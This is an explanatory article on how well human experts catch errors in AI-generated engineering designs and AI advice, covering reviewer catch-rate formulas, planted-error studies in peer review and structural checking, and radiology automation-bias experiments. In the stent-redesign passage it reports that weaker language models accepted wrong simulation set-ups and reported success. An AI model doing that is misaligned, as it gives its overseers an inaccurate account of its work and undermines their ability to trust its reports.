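# Human review of AI-generated designs in engineering and science: whether experts catch the errors

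## What it means to validate an AI-generated design, and how a reviewer's success is measured

In human review of AI-generated designs, an engineer or scientist judges a design, material, molecule or analysis that software produced, before anyone builds, publishes or uses it. A workflow that requires this judgment is usually called human-in-the-loop validation. Many of the designs come from generative design software, which produces candidates from stated goals and constraints, either by optimisation or with a trained model.

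Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. But EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself bring better outcomes. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly argue that including a reviewer in a process diagram does not establish that they can recognise the relevant errors. That ability has to be measured. Few experiments have tested practising engineers, so much of the evidence comes from medicine and from the review of human work.

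### One bracket, from requirements to sign-off

In June 2013 General Electric and GrabCAD, an online community where engineers share computer-aided design (CAD) files, asked the public to redesign a titanium bracket for lifting jet engines. People drew the nearly 700 entries, but researchers have since reused the bracket's geometry and loads to test design software. Its records also cover most of the stages a generated part goes through.

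The first stage is a list of requirements. GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge* specified the alloy, a minimum wall thickness of 0.050 inches, the positions of one pin and four bolts, and four static loads. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) turned a version of the bracket task into checks that a program can run: peak stress of at most 633 megapascals (MPa), no more than 1.0 mm of movement at the pin hole, a mass of at most 1.0 kg, and a margin against buckling. The stress limits differ because GrabCAD told entrants to assume a yield strength of 131 ksi (about 903 MPa) and listed no safety factor, whereas Son and colleagues divided the alloy's ultimate strength by 1.5. A bracket with a peak stress of 800 MPa would pass GrabCAD's limit but fail Son and colleagues' check.

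The next step is to generate the design. *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, by the engineer Ryan McClelland, describes the procedure at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The designer marks the metal that must remain, such as the ring around each bolt hole, and the space that must stay empty, such as room for a tool. The software then adds material between the fixed pieces until the part can carry the loads. It uses only what the designer has entered, so it will probably fill in a bolt hole that nobody marked as empty. For a bracket on its EXCITE telescope, NASA (2024) compared the work of two experts over two days with two AI designs that took about an hour, and rated the AI designs stiffer, stronger and easier to make.

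Automatic filtering removes candidates that a computer cannot process. Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021), in *SimJEB*, filtered the GE bracket entries this way to build training data for surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow physical simulations. Cleaning, done by hand for 67 files, reduced the 635 CAD files to 514. Of those, 411 could be meshed, or divided into the small elements a simulation needs, and 381 gave a result. Such a filter can discard a sound design because of a defect in its file. Of the 254 files lost, some were duplicates or irrelevant, others had gaps in their surfaces, and some crashed the meshing software.

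Whalen and colleagues automated the orienting and meshing but had a person decide whether each file showed a relevant part. Expert review is meant for judgments like this. In NASA's *Generative Design*, McClelland says the algorithms "need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin. In his guide, he also asks for comments from the person who will prepare the part for fabrication and is responsible for the build. Even with experience, none of these people can determine the stress inside a bracket by looking at its shape.

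That requires simulation, usually finite element analysis, which divides the part into small elements and computes how each deforms under load. McClelland requires a detailed analysis before fabrication because the coarse model the software uses during generation misses stress peaks near the bolts. The analysis covers only the loads someone entered.

A physical test, unlike a simulation, loads the real metal. GE and GrabCAD simulated the bracket entries and chose ten finalists. GE then printed all ten in titanium and pulled each with a force of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds (GE, 2013). One failed, and the other nine went on to a twisting test. A broken bracket alone does not show whether the design or the print was at fault, and a single static pull reveals little about how a bracket will hold up over years of service.

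Sign-off is the last step. NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook calls it certification and describes it as an audit, in which an authority examines the evidence from the earlier steps. The authority is reviewing documents, and these won't show a flaw that nobody looked for.

The same handbook distinguishes verification from validation throughout these steps. Verification means checking that the product meets its requirements, and validation means checking that it does what the customer intended in the setting where the customer will use it. People who work with simulations use "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking that a calculation solves its equations correctly. For them, validation means checking that the model agrees with the real world and that the design meets the real need.

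The narrower sense of validation is useful for AI-generated work because software is now far better at verification than at validation. In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent produce finished structural analyses of 50 objects from descriptions of a few words, choosing the supports, loads and materials itself. To verify the solver, they recomputed 47 of the objects by conventional methods, and the displacements differed by a median of about 5 to 7%, or 3% at a finer resolution. They had no comparable check on the agent's choice of loads and supports. Instead, two panels of language models graded those choices, and the panels' agreement was slight to fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.19 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

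### The errors a reviewer may face

Programs catch many broken requirements, the plainest kind of error, but they don't eliminate the problem. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 16 open-ended design tasks, most of them combining optics, electronics and heat. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted a valid design every time, meaning one that passed the checks on geometry, connections and fabrication rules, but only two of the 16 designs reached their performance targets.

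Sometimes the requirement itself is wrong. When the GE challenge opened, an entrant compared the requirements with the drawing and noticed that the angle of the third load did not match. The organisers changed it to 30 degrees from horizontal, and soon afterwards to 42 degrees from vertical. For a 9,500-pound load, the first correction implies an upward pull of 4,750 pounds and the second about 7,060. A bracket could have met the earlier requirements, both in simulation and on the test machine, and still have been designed for the wrong load.

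A simulator can also return a false result. McClelland shows a part with a computed stress of 232.5 MPa at a bolt, an artefact of treating the bolt as infinitely rigid. One element further away the stress is 83 MPa, and McClelland tells engineers to use that figure. Using the higher figure could mean rejecting a sound part, but an error in the other direction is more dangerous because it could mean accepting an unsound one. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra reshape a magnesium stent, but a person still wrote the simulation set-up because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. The team also checked one design in an independent and more complete model. The design had cut strain by 25% on the measure that guided the redesign, but the fuller model showed a smaller improvement, with 14% less strain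 than the original stent after the whole deployment.

Other generated parts cannot be made as drawn, or at all. *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026) describes a generated chassis for a CubeSat, a small box-shaped satellite, that needed further work before manufacture. In one of McClelland's examples, a version of a part with four separate bolt pads was stiffer for its mass than one with joined pads, but the pads bent during machining. An analysis of the finished shape would not have revealed this.

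The last kind of error is a false claim of novelty, which concerns molecules, materials and research ideas more than brackets. A design may work exactly as promised but already be in the literature, and a load test can't show whether it is new.

Scoring a reviewer therefore requires a ground truth, an independent fact to compare with the reviewer's judgment. The right ground truth depends on the type of error. A calculation or measurement determines whether the stress in a bracket exceeds a limit, while checking novelty requires a search of earlier work. If a requirement is wrong, the only ground truth may be what happens when the design is used.

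### Catch rate, false rejection rate and residual flaw rate

Three numbers describe a reviewer's results. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and whatever is left over is the miss rate, m. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer turns away. The residual flaw rate is the share of accepted outputs that are flawed, and it is the number that matters to whoever uses the designs. If a share p of the designs is flawed to begin with, then

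residual flaw rate = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

The share of accepted designs that are flawed is the number of flawed designs accepted divided by the total number accepted. Suppose 20 of 100 designs are flawed, and the reviewer misses 25% of the flawed designs and wrongly rejects 25% of the sound ones. The reviewer then accepts 5 flawed designs and 60 sound ones, so 5 of the 65 accepted designs, or 7.7%, are flawed.

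A second reviewer of the same skill, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would let through a quarter of those five flawed designs. If both must approve, 1.25 flawed and 45 sound designs remain on average, and the residual rate drops to 2.7%. The second review also rejects 15 more sound designs.

Assuming that reviewers' errors are fully independent is optimistic. Suppose half of the first reviewer's five misses are flaws that no reviewer could find, such as a wrong load angle on a sheet that everyone trusts. That leaves 17.5 visible flaws, of which each reviewer misses one in seven. The second reviewer then catches most of the 2.5 visible flaws the first missed but none of the invisible ones, and the residual rate is about 6.0%. A third reviewer raises the rate slightly, because almost no visible flaws remain to be caught and the reviewer still rejects some sound designs.

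| Reviewers who must all accept | Flawed designs passed | Sound designs passed | Residual flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One | 5 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Two, fully independent | 1.25 | 45 | 2.7% |
| Two, with 2.5 flaws invisible to all | 2.86 | 45 | 6.0% |
| Three, with 2.5 flaws invisible to all | 2.55 | 33.75 | 7.0% |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether the overseer has access to the cues to a problem and whether the overseer can detect them. More reviewers help with detection, but if the cues are inaccessible, someone has to bring in different evidence, such as a test or a call to the customer.

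The formula is also very sensitive to p, which can be high for AI output. On 200 CAD tasks, *CADWorld* (Ma, Li and Li, 2026) measured a success rate of 17.5% for the best agent and 87.0% for an expert. Of GPT-6 Astra's 16 valid designs, 14 missed their targets. The reviewer from the worked example would accept on average 3.5 of those 14 and 1.5 of the two good ones, so 70% of the accepted designs would miss their targets. That share is higher than before only because the incoming designs are worse.

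Catch rate alone says little about skill, because anyone can raise it by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the ability to tell flawed from sound and the threshold for rejecting. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer with a 75% catch rate and a 25% false rejection rate has a d′ of 1.35. Gan and Gan give a numerical illustration of the threshold at work: an organisation whose automated checker has just failed detects 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% if it tolerates a rate of 20%. Nobody in it has become any better at the job. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers,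 illustrates the extreme with a 99% catch rate and a 58% false rejection rate. Applied to the hundred designs above, those rates would bring the residual flaw rate down to 0.6% and discard 46 of the 80 sound designs.

### Automation bias and under-reliance

Reviewers of AI output usually also see the system's own confidently worded report, and often the results of automatic checks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. It takes two forms. An engineer may act on wrong advice, such as by approving a bracket because the software reports a comfortable safety margin, even though a hand calculation contradicts it. An engineer may also miss a problem, such as a thin wall, because no warning appeared. Gan and Gan cite 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey that found both forms in experts as well as novices,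 and found that training and instructions had not prevented them.

The opposite of automation bias is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring the machine's output when it is right. When the output under review is the design itself, automation bias raises the miss rate and under-reliance raises the false rejection rate. Automation bias also undermines the case for a second reviewer, since two people who defer to the same clean report will miss the same flaws.

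Studies of advice-taking count these faults differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) considers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. It calls accepting correct advice a hit and accepting incorrect advice a false alarm, and records how often each happens. In studies of error checking, a hit is the rejection of something wrong, so the same word can refer to opposite actions.

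### Why a list of caught errors gives no catch rate

A company might report that its reviewers found 15 flaws in AI-generated designs last year. That is a catch rate of 75% if the designs contained 20 flaws, but only 10% if they contained 150. Calculating the catch rate therefore requires a count of the flaws the reviewers missed.

In the GE challenge, one of the ten finalists broke after passing in simulation. This suggests a residual flaw rate of one in ten, though with so few brackets the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The catch rate and false rejection rate are unknown because GE printed only the finalists. The organisers were also looking for the lightest brackets, so many of the designs they passed over may have been strong enough.

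One remedy is to establish the ground truth for every design, including the rejected ones, which is expensive. Another is to plant known errors in a work and count how many the reviewer finds. Momeni and colleagues tested their automatic evaluators this way, giving them deliberately invalid designs alongside valid ones. With human reviewers the numbers are usually small, and finding all of three planted errors does not show that a reviewer is perfect. A common correction adds half to the number of errors found and one to the number planted, which turns three out of three into 87.5%. *Beyond Accuracy* adds a stricter test by recording whether an overseer who rejected a flawed item also named the requirement it violated, since a generally suspicious overseer will reject some flawed items by luck.

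The total number of flaws can also be estimated without planted errors if two reviewers work independently. The estimate is the number of flaws one reviewer found times the number the other found, divided by the number both found. In the example with invisible flaws, each reviewer catches 15 and both catch about 12.9 of the same flaws, which gives an estimated total of 17.5. This is 2.5 below the true total of 20 because the estimate misses the flaws that neither reviewer could have seen.

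## How many errors experts find in human work: planted errors in papers and design calculations

A low catch rate on AI-generated work would mean little if the same reviewers missed as many errors in human work. Some of the best counts of errors caught in human work come from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the journal reviewers reported.

### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

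In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight errors into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report found two of the errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The study tested whether reviewers do better if the journal hides the authors' names or makes reviewers sign their reports, and neither made any difference to the number of errors found.

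Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three published papers, all describing randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns participants to groups, and were weaker on errors about the context of the study. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment with a fictitious manuscript in which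 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

These averages could be too low, since the reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. The averages for the second and third papers could be too high, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it (2.11 on average) than those who stayed (2.67).

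The share of errors found also differs from the share of flawed papers stopped. On the second paper, reviewers without training named 2.13 of the nine major errors on average, yet 76% of them recommended rejection, because one serious error is enough to reject a paper. A reviewer who had a 29% chance of finding each error, independently, would find at least one of nine about 95% of the time. If the paper had only one error, the chance would be 29%. The rejection rates in the BMJ trial therefore overstate how often reviewers whose usual material has only one or two serious flaws would stop it. If a reviewer names three of the nine errors and the journal returns the paper for correction instead of rejecting it, the author will fix those three and leave the other six. The same would happen with a bracket sent back for redesign.

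Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If two reviewers each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find about half. The real gain is probably smaller, because many of the BMJ's reviewers found the same randomisation error.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit shrank over time. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop and another received a package to study at home. On the second paper, two to three months later, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months after that, the gap had narrowed (3.37 and 3.18, against 2.71) and was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores. Trained reviewers also recommended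 rejection more often, with 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group doing so on the second paper. Some of that increase may reflect harshness instead of skill. All the test papers deserved rejection, so the trial could not measure how often reviewers reject sound papers.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. It rates the certainty of this evidence as low. Both averages come from a single trial of 418 reviewers, and they match the figures for the BMJ's third paper, so they probably aren't independent confirmation.

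### Engineers checking models and calculations

Engineers given a faulty simulation in Savoie and Frey's *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (2012) did about as well as the BMJ's reviewers. The 54 participants worked at Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, and had a median of 12 years' experience. Each used the simulation to adjust a small catapult so that its ball would land 2.44 metres away. Savoie and Frey had swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms in the simulation. They did not mention this, and told the engineers to treat the simulation as something a colleague had sent them. In interviews afterwards, 15 of the 54 engineers (28%) identified the problem without being told there was one.

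That average combines two groups with very different results. Half the engineers changed one setting at a time, and 14 of these 27 found the mistake. The other 27 followed a standard statistical plan, a fractional factorial design, in which any two runs differ in four of the seven settings. Only one of them found it. An engineer can usually predict whether a heavier arm will shorten the throw, but when four settings change at once, the engineer has to estimate four effects and add them up to notice that a result looks wrong.

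Savoie and Frey also filmed the engineers' faces as they heard each result. Engineers who changed one setting at a time looked surprised at 85% of the results that exposed the mistake and 40% of the others, compared with 48% and 42% for those who used the statistical plan. If a surprised look counts as spotting a flaw, d′ (a measure of how well someone tells flawed work from sound work) is about 1.3 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, which is close to guessing. Knowledge of the physics also helped, but an engineer using the statistical plan would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to make up for the harder procedure. The experiment used one simulation, one mistake and volunteers from one company, and Savoie and Frey ask others to repeat it before anyone generalises from it.

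Research on checking structural calculations is older and relies more on models than on counts. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, studied self-checking, detailed checking by an independent engineer, and a broader overview check. Their data on self-checking came from engineering students' exam answers, and the rest came from surveys of practising engineers. For one survey, they planted several errors in the wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame. They then examined how the detection rate varied with the size of the error, its effect on the design and the time the engineers spent.

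Earlier theorists had made detection depend on time alone. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, describe one such model, in which the chance of finding an error follows an exponential curve:

chance of detection after time t = 1 − e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the average time needed to find an error. If the first hour of checking finds half the errors, the second finds half of what remains. Stewart and Melchers concluded from the wind-load survey that the existing models were too simple, and their own models also include the size of the error and the checker's experience. The exponential curve has a further problem, which is that it implies a checker with enough time will find everything. That can't be true of a wrong load that the checker also believes to be right.

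*Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) shows which errors designers would remove by checking whether their own results look reasonable. A computer simulated the 11-step design of a concrete beam many times, introducing errors at rates taken mostly from studies of people, such as 1.28% for a single arithmetic operation and 2% for reading a chart. Whenever a result looked unreasonable, the simulated designer redid earlier steps.

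| Step in which the error occurs | Errors per 1,000 designs before self-correction | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-step calculation | 78 | 6 | 93% |
| Five-step calculation | 65 | 12 | 82% |
| Three-step calculation | 38 | 4 | 89% |
| Two-step calculation | 24 | 5 | 79% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing steel bars from a table | 12 | 12 | 1% |
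| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

An arithmetic slip can put an answer out by a factor of ten or more, and a beam of that size looks absurd. Someone who misreads a table tends to pick up a neighbouring value, which looks as plausible as the right one. The overall figure of 73% is generous because Stewart had the simulated designer question any beam depth more than 50% away from the correct one, whereas a real designer has to judge from experience what depth to expect.

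*Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) simulated the design of a concrete beam in a Dutch office building to estimate what a second person adds. Without any checking, 78% of the designs had no error in the amount of steel at the top of the beam. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and a superior's check raised it to 89%. The superior removed only about a quarter of the errors left after self-checking, but these included nearly all the cases with far too little steel. As a result, the estimated chance of structural failure fell much further, from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000 for an experienced designer's frame and from 5.2 to 1.0 in 1,000 for a single beam. In an earlier version of the model, described in *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (de Haan, 2012), supervision reduced the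 chance of failure by a factor of 2.4 to 4.0.

If real checkers behave this way, counting errors understates the value of a check, because the remaining flaws are mostly the less dangerous ones. But the result follows largely from how the model works, since its superior reconsiders a design only when the outcome falls outside set limits. De Haan and colleagues call the underlying error rates quite subjective and recommend the model only for comparing design processes.

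### HAWK: a flaw that two years of review missed

Large errors are easier to notice than small ones, but some serious flaws don't produce a strange-looking number. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review but was not yet in use when, in July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a method that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, and breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2^128 steps, while breaking a 64-bit key takes about 2^64. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published,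 as PostQuantum.com reported that September in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*.

How much an approval lowers the chance that a design contains a flaw depends on how likely the reviewers were to find that flaw. Suppose a design has a 20% chance of containing a certain kind of flaw, and reviewers never reject a sound design. If they miss a quarter of such flaws, their approval lowers the chance to about 6%. If they miss nine in ten, it lowers the chance only to about 18%. For a subtle flaw like HAWK's, the miss rate is probably closer to nine in ten.

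In the HAWK case, a different kind of search found in 60 hours a flaw that two years of review had missed, though this doesn't show that people would never have found it. The case can't be used to estimate the miss rate, because it is a single case that became known only when someone found the flaw. A full count of such flaws would be hard to complete, since no number of failed attacks proves that a scheme is sound.

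### What changes when the author is an AI

All these reviewers were checking work that people had produced or had deliberately added errors to. The clearest measured difference between that work and AI output is the share that is flawed. Suppose a reviewer misjudges a quarter of the flawed designs and a quarter of the sound ones. At the success rates CADWorld measured, about 5% of the expert designs the reviewer accepted would be flawed, compared with about 61% of those accepted from the best AI agent. The AI figure would fall quickly with a better agent.

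AI also produces designs faster than people do, as NASA found when it compared human and AI designs for a telescope bracket. It is reasonable to guess that more designs will mean worse review, because each would get less time. Ren and colleagues point out that errors reach the finished structure when a project budgets too little for checking. In the BMJ trial, reviewers spent less time on their third paper than on the earlier ones and found slightly more errors, but this is only weak evidence about the effect of review time, because the papers differed and the weaker reviewers had tended to drop out.

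People often worry that reviewers will trust AI output because it reads fluently, but fluent human work can have the same effect. The BMJ made its test papers from published articles, so the planted errors sat in professional prose, and the catch rate of about 30% already includes any harm from that fluency. Some reviewers discovered where the papers had come from and assumed they must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder. None of these experiments compared the same error in polished and clumsy prose, so the effect of fluency alone is still a supposition.

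The idea that reviewers will miss AI's errors because the errors are of unfamiliar kinds is also mostly inference, though the catapult experiment gives it some support. Engineers noticed the swapped masses when they could predict what a change should do. Generative software may alter a part's thickness, holes and ribs at once, which leaves a reviewer in much the same position as the engineers who changed four settings. Savoie and Frey recommend making at least a few comparisons simple enough to understand fully. A reviewer could do this with an AI design by asking for a version that differs in one feature and predicting the result before running the simulation.

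Finally, there is no human designer to question. Knowing who the author is seems to matter little, since hiding the names made no difference to how many errors reviewers found in Godlee and colleagues' experiment. The experiment did not test whether being able to question the author helps. In the GE bracket challenge, an entrant's question led the organisers to correct the angle of a load. People had written that requirement, and reviewers can still ask such questions where people write the requirements. A reviewer can also ask a language model why it made a rib so thin, but the model may come up with its explanation afterwards, with little connection to how it arrived at the design.

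## What wrong AI advice does to experienced doctors

Unlike the journal reviewers and engineers in these experiments, doctors who read scans increasingly have an AI's opinion to rely on. Medicine has the clearest experiments on what happens when that opinion is wrong, because researchers can show many specialists the same image and decide in advance what the AI will appear to conclude.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

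In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point towards cancer. No AI was involved, and the researchers supplied the suggested categories themselves through a convincing interface. Images in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show the interface loading a mammogram, appearing to evaluate it and then displaying a heatmap that the reader could switch off. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

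The table gives the results for those 40. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and the last column is a weighted average of the two columns before it.

| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
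| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The AI's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, and the very experienced readers scored only slightly above 70%.

When the AI's suggestion was right, readers in all three groups wrongly rejected it 18% to 20% of the time by choosing another category. Experience made much more difference to how often they caught wrong suggestions, which was at least 20%, 25% and 46% of the time. The true rates may be higher, because some readers may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category. The inexperienced readers corrected wrong suggestions at about the same rate as they replaced right ones with wrong answers.

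Experience also helped more when the suggested category was too high than when it was too low. Inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high much more readily, with an average bias score of 4.0 against 1.2 for the very experienced. When the suggestion was too low, the three groups missed problems at similar rates, according to Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments.

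The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has several weaknesses. The radiologists did not read the mammograms without advice, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so some of the gap could arise because the 12 images with wrong advice were harder. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The high error rate may not have exaggerated the effect, though, because readers who see many errors have more reason to become suspicious. Earlier work that Romeo and Conti cite found that people trust automation more as it becomes more accurate. The objection about the error rate is also weaker in engineering, where the best agent in CADWorld failed more than 80% of its design tasks.

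A 2018 experiment on heart tracings had a similar result. Bond and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti summarise, gave 30 physicians automated diagnoses, half of them incorrect in one condition. Incorrect diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among doctors specialising in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among the others.

### When the AI misses a cancer

A commercial AI tool can mislead doctors by marking something harmless or by leaving a cancer unmarked. Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested both kinds of error, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026). Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service judged 60 mammograms unaided and then again six weeks later with such a tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including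 14 cancers it missed and 14 harmless mammograms it marked as suspicious.

On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Because the same readers had already judged the same images alone, this study has the baseline that the Dratsch experiment lacked. The readers also searched slightly less with the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second against 0.47 unaided. This small difference seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't flagged it.

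The false marks did not do this damage. Of the harmless mammograms that the AI had marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Perhaps the marks gave them a specific spot to examine and dismiss, or the low suspicion scores on some marks reassured them. The study had only ten readers, with little experience of working with AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also notes that it used one vendor's software and included few healthy cases that the AI had handled correctly.

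Experts resisted false marks in brain scans too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. Some scans had a harmless feature that the AI marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readings, the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers, but the contrast with the inexperienced readers is large.

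### Physicians with a flawed language model

A language model gives a doctor a written diagnosis with reasons, which resembles what an engineer receives from an AI design tool more than a mark on a scan does. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how errors in such advice affect doctors, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half received unmodified recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When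 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Doctors given unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unmodified advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice.

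These averages dilute the effect, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If that group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the flawed ones. The trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points implies a figure nearer 54%. Both figures are far higher than most radiologists achieved with wrong BI-RADS suggestions, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The doctors in this trial had more than 12 minutes per case and could use other references, and some never opened the advice.

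Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the results do not show that the training failed. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap could reflect the loss of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence of such harm from a simulation in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their unaided level.

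A few later simulations are closer to clinical work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a 2026 trial in which an AI made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and it also reports a sign of over-reliance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also from 2026, gave trainee doctors wrong risk estimates for breast images and counted a response as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure is stricter than a fall in accuracy because it excludes mistakes that differ from the AI's, but it still includes cases where a trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

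Doctors also ignore advice that would have helped them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most.

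Scepticism about AI does little to protect experts from its errors. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from an AI, but they still relied on it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about the same harm whether it was attributed to a human expert or an AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be how people take advice from any source when they are unsure.

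### How strong the effect is in ordinary work

In most of these experiments, the participants knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that such artificial conditions account for much of the effect. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts tasks that were not part of their jobs. Three studies with experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias had experts do realistic tasks.

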